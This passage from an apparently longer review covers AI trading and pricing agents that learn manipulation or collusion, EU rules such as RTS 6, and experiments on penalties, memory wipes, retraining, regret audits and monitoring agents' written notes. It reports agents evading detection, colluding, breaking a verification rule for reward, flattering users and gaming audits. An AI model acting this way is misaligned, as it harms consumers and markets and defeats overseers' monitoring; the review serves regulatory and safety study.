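| Regulators notice 20% of cases and can prove intent in a quarter of those | 5% | €0.5 million |
| Regulators notice 20% of cases and don't need to prove intent | 20% | €2 million |
| Regulators notice only 5% of cases and don't need to prove intent | 5% | €0.5 million |

Manipulation is profitable in the first situation but not in the second, so an effects test like the EU's can restore deterrence when intent is hard to prove. The test fails to deter manipulation in the third situation, where the agent has become harder to catch. An agent could learn to evade detection, as Wang and Wellman's spoofing program did.

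The best reply to Azzutti and colleagues is that a firm chooses to use an opaque program, and the law can make it bear the risk. Azzutti's own account of where opacity comes from supports this. Some firms keep their methods secret to protect a competitive advantage, some lack staff who understand them, and some use methods too complex to explain. Even in the last case, the firm could have used a simpler program, or kept this one out of the market until it had been properly tested.

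*AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a report by the Dutch financial markets regulator (AFM), says firms "remain fully accountable" for what their systems do, and that using self-learning models does not dilute this responsibility. A regulator can also see that a system's large orders never fill without understanding the neural network that places them.

This answers the argument about intent better than the argument about detection, because a firm can't be punished for manipulation that nobody notices, however strict the law. It also works less well when several programs cause harm by reacting to each other, since each firm might have tested its own program carefully and found nothing wrong.

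In *AI-driven Market Manipulation and Limits of the EU law enforcement regime*, Azzutti (2022) recommends defining manipulation by the harm it does and adding several layers of liability. Azzutti also suggests using private "bounty-hunters" to help the authorities enforce the rules. Azzutti's dissertation adds a shared EU system for monitoring trading across markets, since an agent could post misleading orders on one exchange and profit on another.

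### Duties that apply before any harm

EU law doesn't wait for manipulation to happen. Under MiFID II, the main EU law on investment services, a technical standard called RTS 6 sets out what firms must do if they trade by algorithm:

- **Testing.** The firm must test an algorithm before using it or substantially changing it, in an environment separate from the live market. It must check that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways.
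- **Limits on orders.** Automatic checks must block orders that are too large or too far from the market price.
- **Monitoring.** Staff must watch trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. A separate surveillance system must look for signs of manipulation.
- **Shut-off.** The firm must be able to cancel all its unfilled orders immediately.
- **Annual review.** The firm must assess and validate its systems every year.

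These duties apply regardless of intent, which makes them useful against learned manipulation. In the example, the surveillance system should flag the large orders that never fill, and the shut-off lets staff stop the agent the same day. The order limits would help less, because each bait order could be within the permitted size and close to the market price.

In February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) issued its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, which guides national regulators on how to supervise compliance with these rules. ESMA holds firms responsible for all their algorithms, including those they buy from outside suppliers, and expects them to test and document any material change of strategy. According to Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, tests should check that an algorithm doesn't facilitate abusive practices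 or disrupt the market.

According to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, a firm must also be able to explain how AI affects its algorithms' decisions, and its compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the systems work. Decisions that involve a neural network may be difficult to explain. An annex to the Dutch AFM's earlier report, *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, lists the parts of RTS 6 that poor explainability might affect.

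An agent that keeps learning after release may soon follow a different policy from the one the firm tested. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* notes that each strategy must be testable and distinguishable from others, but it isn't obvious when gradual learning amounts to a new strategy. A firm could avoid the question by freezing the policy before release and repeating the tests whenever it retrains the agent.

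Mizuta's program manipulated prices only in a market that reacted to its trades, so a firm could run extensive tests on past data, which doesn't react to trades, and never see the manipulation.

The EU's AI Act sets stricter duties for uses it classes as high-risk, but algorithmic trading is not one of them. *AI Governance in Algorithmic Trading* (Azzutti, 2024), a dissertation, compares the Act with the rules on algorithmic trading and proposes similar risk-based requirements for trading programs. ESMA's briefing is not binding, so it clarifies existing duties without adding to them.

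### What regulators have said and done

Financial regulators now discuss agents that learn to manipulate or collude. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. *Financial Market Manipulation Disguised as Innovation* (Bigamudra, 2026) reports that Lisa Cook, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, has said trading algorithms can learn to collude without any human coordinating or intending it.

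The AFM similarly said in April 2026 that AI can influence prices without prior agreement. In its report, it lists harmful outcomes from self-learning trading algorithms among the main risks to capital markets, and tells firms to prevent deceptive behaviour such as exploiting loopholes in a model's objectives. It also describes a deliberately extreme future scenario in which agents learn to avoid the trading patterns that trigger regulators' alerts.

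The same report says that supervisors should define clear standards of accountability before firms deploy AI trading agents on a large scale. This is slightly at odds with its statement that firms are already fully accountable. The principle may be clear, but firms still have no published standard for how much testing is enough.

The AFM told Dutch firms to concentrate on AI, among other topics, in this year's RTS 6 self-assessments, according to TradeInformer's *Dutch regulator AFM warns AI-driven trading raises manipulation risk, tightens algorithmic oversight* (2026). The UK kept its own versions of the Market Abuse Regulation and RTS 6 after leaving the EU, and the Financial Conduct Authority reviewed trading firms' algorithm controls in 2025. IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, published a consultation report on the uses and risks of AI in capital markets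 in March 2025.

No firm is known to have been penalised for manipulation that its trading agent learned by itself. Regulators do pursue ordinary spoofing. According to Byrd, the CFTC filed and resolved 16 cases in 2020, including a record settlement of $920 million. The lack of cases involving learning agents may mean that such manipulation is rare, that firms catch it in testing, or that surveillance systems built to recognise human spoofers are missing it.

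## Setting objectives and monitoring agents that interact

Regulators tell firms to test and supervise their agents, but this helps only if firms know what safeguards and tests work. Researchers have tried warning agents, penalizing them, adding another seller, giving them new partners, wiping their memories and retraining them. Telling agents not to collude has been the least reliable approach. Changing what they earn from collusion has usually worked better, at least when the change came before the agents had settled into a habit. Monitoring can catch some problems, but no method can yet certify that a group of agents is competing.

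### Warnings, penalties and a third seller

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, reran Fish and colleagues' two-seller market with DeepSeek-V3.1. Some agents received the cautious instructions and others the version with the undercutting reminder. Garra then tried three remedies:

- a warning in the instructions that someone was monitoring the market
- a penalty that a simulated regulator deducted from each seller's profit
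- a third seller that drew its prices at random from around the competitive price of 1.47

The penalty was the chance of detection multiplied by the seller's accumulated overcharge, so it grew as prices rose further above the competitive level and stayed there longer. The agents observed their reduced profits but not the formula. The price index in the table is like profit gain but measures prices, with 0 for the competitive price and 1 for the monopoly price.

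| Remedy | Average price, cautious instructions | Price index, cautious instructions | Average price, undercutting reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 1.40 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 0.24 | 1.45 |
| Penalty | 1.51 | 0.08 | 1.43 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | −0.37 | 1.29 |

The warning removed more than half of the excess, but prices stayed above the competitive level in six of the seven runs with cautious instructions. With the penalty, prices stayed above that level in three. By the last 50 rounds, the penalty took less than 5 per cent of those sellers' profits on average, and Garra found no clear sign in their notes that they had noticed a regulator. An agent can apparently respond to a changed reward without understanding why it changed. But this regulator knew the competitive price, which a real one would have to estimate.

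The third seller had the largest effect, although it wasn't trying to undercut anyone. Part of that effect is ordinary competition, since an extra seller also lowers the competitive price, here to about 1.38. An authority also can't add a new petrol station whenever two existing ones stop competing.

The wording of the instructions affected prices more than the warning or the penalty did. Replacing the cautious version with the undercutting reminder lowered the average price by 0.33, compared with 0.22 for the penalty. Changing the wording takes little effort, but it doesn't seem to work on every model, since Fish and colleagues' GPT-4 agents still charged 1.69 with the same reminder. The ranking of the remedies is tentative because it rests on a single model and only seven runs of each version.

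*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written ban on collusion with enforced rules. In its simulated market, firms sell several products and choose how much of each to produce. Earlier work had found that language models in this market tend to divide the products between them. One group of agents received a written constitution that prohibited collusion. Another was subject to a public rulebook that set out the penalties for suspicious conduct and how a firm could return to good standing. For the second group, one program opened cases based on market results, and another applied the penalties and recorded them in a log that nobody could rewrite.

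Severe collusion fell from 45 of the 90 runs without any rules (50 per cent) to five runs with enforcement (5.6 per cent). The written ban made no reliable difference. The enforcement system never altered an agent's decisions, so the improvement came from the agents' response to the rules and penalties.

The system used market results to look for collusion, and the researchers used them to measure it. Agents might have learned to avoid the penalized patterns while restricting competition in another way. Byrd's spoofing detector had the same weakness, because it was used both to guide the agents and to evaluate them.

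### Marketplaces that reward price cuts

An online marketplace decides which sellers shoppers see, so it can change how much a seller earns by cutting its price without fining anyone. In the earlier example, two sellers each earn 10 a round at the high price, 15 when undercutting and 5 after retaliation, and the high price holds if their discount factor is at least 0.5. If the marketplace shows the cheaper seller to more shoppers, so that undercutting earns 19, the threshold rises to 9 ÷ 14, or about 0.64. Sellers with a discount factor of 0.95 would still keep the price high.

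Suppose the marketplace also keeps favouring the seller that cut its price, so that this seller earns 11 a round even after its rival retaliates. Undercutting then earns more in every round than keeping the high price, so the sellers can't sustain the high price, however much they value future profits.

*Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studied rules of this general kind. In theory, the rules can greatly benefit buyers even when sellers are infinitely patient and want to collude. In simulations, buyers sometimes got those benefits only when the rules took past behaviour into account and treated sellers unequally. Such rules stopped the algorithms from taking turns serving customers and splitting the profits, and prices ended up low.

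With this approach, a marketplace does not need to prove collusion or inspect anyone's software. But shoppers see fewer sellers, and a seller who loses a prominent position because of last month's prices may reasonably call the rule unfair. The approach also works only where one company controls what buyers see, which rules out most petrol stations.

### When collusion outlasts its reward

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono found that agents that learn to collude because of a reward often keep colluding after the reward is removed. Pairs of language model agents each checked a piece of code and then judged each other's work. The rule allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after receiving the complete log of that work. The logs ran from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, but the agents could exchange only two rounds of 200-character messages, so the rule always required them to reject.

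The rule required agents to reject summaries, but the reward encouraged accepting them. Agents received ten points when their verdict matched whether the work was actually correct, and it usually was. They rejected summaries at first, then learned to accept them.

"Collusion" is a loose term for this behavior, because no customer overpays and accepting a good summary is a sensible response to a rule the agents could not follow. Cahyono agrees that the agents adapted reasonably at first, but sees their later behavior as the problem. Once a pair had accepted each other's work twice, Cahyono saved their history and resumed from it with one change. There were 15 such histories for each of three models. The table shows how often both agents then accepted unverified work.

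| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| The reward stopped, and the agents knew | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Ten-point penalty, no explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Ten-point penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories wiped, reward continued | 12% | 79% | 16% |

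The penalty cancelled the ten points that a correct acceptance earned, yet most pairs carried on. This seems to contradict Garra, whose agents responded to a penalty nobody had explained to them. One likely reason for the difference is that Garra's penalty applied from the start of a 300-round market, while Cahyono's pairs had only four episodes to unlearn something that had been working. Penalties may therefore be better at preventing a habit than at breaking one, though no experiment has compared the two directly.

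Wiping both memories ended the behaviour completely only when the reward had stopped too. While the reward continued, the DeepSeek pairs were soon accepting unverified work in 79 per cent of episodes again. Deleting part of the memory was unreliable even after the reward had stopped. Cahyono tried removing the past messages, the private notes or the reasons for earlier verdicts from each of the three models, and the behaviour continued in eight of the nine cases. An operator who deletes only an agent's private notes would probably not stop the behaviour.

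Replacing one agent also makes the intervention look more successful than it is. After the reward was stopped, every new agent rejected unverified work, but the agent that remained still accepted it in 73, 99 or 56 per cent of its verdicts, depending on the model.

The most effective remedy was making the rule possible to follow. Cahyono lifted the message limit, told the agents they could now send complete logs, and planted faulty work. Agents that had twice approved each other's unverified work accepted the faulty work in only two of 135 cases.

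Limiting what agents can do can make them less safe. In the checking game, the restriction on communication caused the problem. But other restrictions help. Byrd's trading agent couldn't spoof when it had only three actions, and taking away a private channel stops agents from writing to each other about prices. Whether a designer should add or remove an action depends on what the agents need in order to do the job properly.

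It is unknown whether price-fixing is equally persistent. Cahyono tried two market settings, but neither gave a usable test because newly started agents had no habit of competing to compare against.

### Rewarding evidence instead of outcomes

A developer can change an agent's behavior by retraining it, even without changing its memory or reward. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) retrained agents in a longer version of the same checking game, with ten episodes and five rounds of messages.

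They first explain why an obvious fix fails. In their version, the partner's work was correct 87 per cent of the time. An agent that accepted without evidence therefore earned an average of 0.87 × 10 = 8.7 points for its verdict, while one that followed the rule earned 1.3. A developer could penalise agents for accepting bad work, but the penalty has to grow as the partner gets better. Suppose a right verdict earns 1, a wrong one costs 1, and accepting bad work costs an extra λ. If the partner is right with probability p, accepting blindly still pays whenever

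λ < (4p − 2) ÷ (1 − p)

The extra penalty must be more than 11 times the ordinary reward at p = 0.87, and more than 36 times at p = 0.95. More competent agents therefore need larger penalties to keep them checking each other, though a developer might expect the opposite.

Luo and colleagues instead based the training reward on the evidence the agent had received:

| What the agent had received | Accept | Reject |
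|---|---|---|
| Complete log, and the verdict is right | +1 | +1 |
| Complete log, and the verdict is wrong | −1 | −1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

The researchers also rewarded each agent for doing its own task correctly, because a version without that reward got worse at the task. They trained Qwen3.6-27B, an openly available model, on 192 interactions of six episodes each and tested it on ten new sequences of tasks. The share of episodes in which both agents accepted without evidence fell from 65 per cent to 1 per cent. The agents completed 86.5 per cent of their own tasks correctly, compared with 87 per cent before. They had not learned to reject everything, since they still accepted 92 per cent of the time when the complete log arrived.

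The agents followed the rule during the test even though they still received the old feedback, which marked them wrong whenever they rejected correct work. This is better evidence of a lasting change than if they had followed the rule with no incentive to break it.

The method depends on a check that a computer can do reliably. A program can confirm that a complete log arrived, but not that 1.80 is a competitive price. The method might suit the booking chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained, because a developer can check whether a ticket exists instead of asking whether the user was pleased. It is much harder to apply to a therapy conversation, where the harm may appear months later.

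### Why testing agents one at a time is not enough

A firm that tested one of Cahyono's agents before releasing it could have missed the collusion. In 450 episodes across the three models, agents that never received a reward never both accepted unverified work. Once the same models had played together for a reward, they routinely approved each other's unchecked work.

A test with two agents and a reward could also miss the problem if it is too short. None of Luo and colleagues' untrained agents accepted without evidence in the first episode, but more than half had done so by the third and all had by the sixth.

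A pricing agent can pass an individual test because of an ability that makes it risky in a group. Fish and colleagues chose their model using its ability to find the monopoly price when it was the only seller. That is good performance for a lone seller, but the test doesn't measure what the agent will do when its rival is equally good at finding high prices. Similarly, a vending machine agent can't form a cartel until there is another agent to accept its offer.

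The number of group tests grows quickly. Five models can form 15 different pairs of sellers and 70 different groups of four, if a group can include copies of the same model. Every change of instructions multiplies the number again. In Lee's markets, which used models from four developers, the results for a pair could be hard to predict from how each model behaved with copies of itself.

A firm also has no access to its competitors' agents. Asking a rival for a copy of its pricing program, or arranging a joint test, could be the kind of contact that competition authorities look for. The firm could test its agent against copies of itself, popular language models and a few simple pricing rules, but the firm's actual rivals may behave differently.

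Testing agents one at a time before approving them is more informative if an agent's good behaviour persists when its partner behaves badly. Luo and colleagues tested this by pairing a trained agent with an untrained one. The trained agent accepted without evidence in only 8.5 per cent of its verdicts, while its partner still did so in 69 per cent. Since the pair can collude only if both agents accept, one trained agent was almost enough to prevent collusion.

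A single competitive seller has limited influence on a market. In Lee's experiment, DeepSeek agents undercut their Gemini rivals, but both kinds of agent still earned far more than they would have under competition.

### What prices can reveal

A price screen is a statistical test that checks market data for patterns that could indicate collusion. For example, it might flag two petrol stations whose margins rise together by three cents a litre and stay there while wholesale prices are flat. An authority can screen a whole country's petrol stations at once without access to anyone's software.

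A screen identifies markets that deserve a closer look, but it can't establish why prices rose. For example, the new German fuel-price rules of April 2026 would probably have triggered the petrol screen at thousands of stations. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, add that a screen may not show which agent is responsible.

Many collusion screens look for patterns that human cartels leave, and nobody knows how well these match the patterns that learning programs produce. In *Detecting Algorithmic Collusion by Algorithms*, An, Xu and Zhu (2025) therefore gave the competition authority its own learning program. Two Q-learning firms chose how much to produce, and a third Q-learner decided when to audit them. The auditor received a reward for catching firms whose output was too low and a penalty for each audit.

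Without the auditor, the firms produced 18 per cent less than the competitive quantity when their costs were fixed, and 5 per cent less when their costs varied at random. With the auditor, firms whose costs were fixed raised their output to the competitive level or above. Firms whose costs varied did so only if the auditor's reward for catching collusion was at least about twice the cost of an audit.

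The results held when the auditor could see only prices. But An and colleagues supplied the rule for deciding whether the firms had colluded, so the auditor's only task was to learn when an audit was worthwhile. It also found out immediately after each audit whether they had colluded. A competition authority may investigate for years before it finds out whether a suspicion was right, so it has very few examples to learn from. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its main contribution for now is to show that firms' programs can learn to respond to an auditor.

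### Testing a frozen policy

An investigator who can run the pricing program can test it as well as watch its prices. The standard test, from Calvano and colleagues, forces a price cut and measures the response. The 2026 audit showed that undercutting can be profitable over several rounds even when a single cut isn't, so a tester should also search for the most profitable longer plan. It also helps to subtract from the measured response how a seller that maximizes only its current-round profit would respond.

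Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, are sceptical of relying on such tests. They quote Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show their absence". Testers can try only a tiny share of the possible situations, and the simulated ones may differ from those the program meets in the market. A program could also behave well only when it is being tested, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

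For these reasons, passing a test doesn't guarantee that a program won't collude, but a failed test is still informative. If a program responds to a rival's discount by cutting its price far more than an ordinary competitor would, its owner has evidence of possible collusion before any customer has paid a higher price.

### The regret audit

Hartline and colleagues propose examining what the program actually did in the market. Their audit asks whether a seller could have earned more by charging different prices while its rivals charged what they really charged. The answer is the seller's regret:

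regret = the largest value, over all swap rules σ, of (1/T) × Σ [u(σ(pₜ), xₜ) − u(pₜ, xₜ)]

where u(p, x) = (p − c) × x(p)

- pₜ is the price the seller charged in round t, and T is the number of rounds.
- xₜ(p) is how much it would have sold at price p in that round, given its rivals' actual prices.
- c is its cost per unit, so u is its profit.
- σ is a rule that swaps each price the seller used for another, such as "whenever you charged 1.80, charge 1.65 instead".

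If a seller earned 0.30 a period and the best swap rule would have earned it 0.36 against the same rivals, its regret is 0.06. A seller that learns to respond well to its rivals should have a regret close to zero in the long run. But two sellers at the monopoly price in Calvano and colleagues' market would each have a regret of 0.075, because each earns 0.337 and could have earned 0.412 by undercutting.

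The calculation leaves out retaliation by design. A patient seller may be right not to undercut a rival that would start a price war, but it still fails the audit because it passed up the immediate profit. A seller whose program never learned that undercutting was profitable also fails. The auditor therefore doesn't have to decide whether a Q-learner has learned a threat of retaliation or simply learned badly, a question researchers have argued about for years.

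A seller whose program charges too little can fail as well. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* argues that this is acceptable because good pricing algorithms are readily available and a firm has no business reason to use a bad one. This is fair to a large retailer but rather harsh on a small shop whose repricing tool works poorly.

The swap rules matter because a seller can charge different prices to different buyers. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, a seller recognises shoppers who won't pay much and charges them 0.30. It charges everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned it more, so a simpler test that compares its profit with the best fixed price would pass it. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, and the audit detects this. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* shows that the simpler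 test can pass two sellers with high prices even when neither knows anything special about its customers.

### The data an audit needs

xₜ(p) is hard to work out because nobody sees what a seller would have sold at a price it didn't charge. In the original version, the seller's program must give every possible price at least a small chance in each round and record those chances. If the program charges 1.65 5 per cent of the time, the auditor counts each sale at that price 20 times to make up for the rounds in which the program charged something else.

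Few sellers want to charge absurd prices occasionally just to give an auditor data. The refined version lets them avoid some prices, but a seller can pass only if its regret would be low even under the worst-case assumption about the prices it never tries.

Both versions may need a lot of data. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* describes the audit as best suited to online markets with very frequent sales. A shop that makes only a few sales a week could wait a long time for a reliable result.

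### What low regret does not rule out

A seller can pass the audit by acting as if its costs were higher than they are. The auditor may know only a range of possible costs, in which case it uses the one that produces the lowest regret. In Calvano and colleagues' market, two sellers that both charge 1.78 would look perfectly competitive if each unit cost them 1.35 to make, but the true cost is 1. In the refined study, Q-learners with high prices failed the audit when the auditor had a narrow and accurate range of costs, and passed when the range extended far above the true cost.

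A second gap, which Hartline and colleagues acknowledge, is that a seller can ignore information that would have led it to charge less. They think the law already tolerates this from human sellers.

An auditor also has to examine every seller, because in Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' example only the seller that draws its prices at random would fail the audit.

The formula uses only prices, so it could miss a cartel that divides up the market. If one vending machine agent agrees to sell only water and another only crisps, each faces no competition for its own product. The monopoly price is then each agent's most profitable response to what the other is doing, so both have low regret. The agents' emails would be much better evidence of such an agreement than their prices.

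The audit also does not test for manipulation. A chatbot that flatters its users into giving high ratings has zero regret by this standard, because it has chosen the replies that earn the most reward.

Finally, passing an audit clears the program only for the period of trading that was audited. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* gives the example of a seller that flips a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one. If the coin selects the competitive one, the seller passes. An authority would therefore have to repeat the audit for as long as the seller uses the software.

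### Reading what the agents write

Lee and Park tested whether a regulator could detect collusion by reading the reasons that language model agents write for their prices. They ran nine models in two-seller markets and eight of those models in three-seller markets, with each run lasting 300 rounds.

They made two comparisons. For the first, another model listed the causes and effects that an agent mentioned, such as "my rival's price affects my sales", and statistical tests looked for the same links in the actual results. For the second, software classified both the agent's words and its prices as competitive, cooperative or neutral. The four models whose profits exceeded the competitive level were:

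| Model | Profit gain, two sellers | Profit gain, three sellers | Accuracy of stated causes, two sellers (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 |

GPT-5 gave the most accurate account of what drove its market, but its profits were well above the competitive level. Across all nine models, accurate reasoning had no clear relationship with competitive pricing, although nine models are too few to detect a weak one.

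The claim in the paper's subtitle that monitoring written reasoning "cannot detect collusion" goes further than its results. The two Claude models stated cooperative intentions and priced accordingly, so Lee and Park themselves say that a regulator could identify the coordination by reading the models' reasoning. Checking only whether the reasoning was accurate would be a mistake, because a model can set a high price and describe it accurately.

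Their measure of intent is also rough. It counts a price as cooperative only if it is clearly above the rival's previous price, so a seller that exactly matched a monopoly price every round would count as neutral.

Notes were a better warning in the checking game. Luo and colleagues examined published records of 100 Qwen3.6 agents and found that 98 had written a private note relaxing the rule before they first broke it. After such a note, agents that were still rejecting switched to accepting in the next episode 64 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent after other notes. Someone reading the notes could often have stepped in before an agent broke the rule.

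Retraining made the notes of Luo and colleagues' model a poorer guide to its actions. The retrained model still wrote notes relaxing the rule after about a third of the rejections that the feedback called wrong, but it acted on only 9 per cent of those notes, compared with 72 per cent before training. A monitor tuned on the old model would therefore raise many false alarms about the new one. It is more worrying when a monitor misses harmful behaviour. This could happen with Lee's GPT agents, which charged the highest prices while hardly mentioning cooperation.

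### What a deployer could record and test

Before releasing an agent, a firm can run it for hundreds of rounds with copies of itself, models from other developers and simple pricing rules. It should also try several reasonable versions of the agent's instructions. A trading firm needs a simulated market that reacts to the agent's orders. A chatbot developer should report results separately for vulnerable users.

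After release, the useful records are mostly things that the firm can't reconstruct later:

- the exact model, instructions and settings in use at each moment
- everything the agent could see when it chose a price, including its own notes
- the price it chose, the probability it gave to other prices if it randomises, and the resulting sales
- the cost per unit that the firm entered into the software
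- every message it exchanged with other agents

A firm should log its true costs, because this closes the largest loophole in the regret audit. It should also repeat the group tests whenever it changes the model or its instructions, and whenever an important competitor enters the market or changes its software.

| Step | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|
| Long tests with groups of agents | Good. Several experiments found problems that short or individual tests would have missed |
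| Forced price changes on a frozen policy | Good for finding suspicious responses, weaker for explaining them |
| Changing the reward before release | Promising. It worked in a checking game and, with a penalty, in one small pricing experiment |
| Regret audit of live prices | Mathematical proofs and simulations, but no published trial on a real market |
| Price screens | Similar statistics detected higher petrol margins in Germany, but could not establish the cause |
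| Reading notes and messages | Mixed. It works when agents write down what they are about to do |
| Wiping memory after fixing the reward | Worked for all three models in one checking game, untested on prices |
| A written ban on its own | Weak. It made no reliable difference in the largest test |

The firm best placed to carry out most of these steps also profits from high prices, so it may not look very hard for collusion. A marketplace has less of a conflict of interest, and it has more data because it sees every seller's prices and sales. Hartline and colleagues suggest that companies such as eBay and Airbnb may want to recommend only pricing algorithms that pass an audit, since recommending one known to keep prices high could expose the marketplace to a price-fixing claim.
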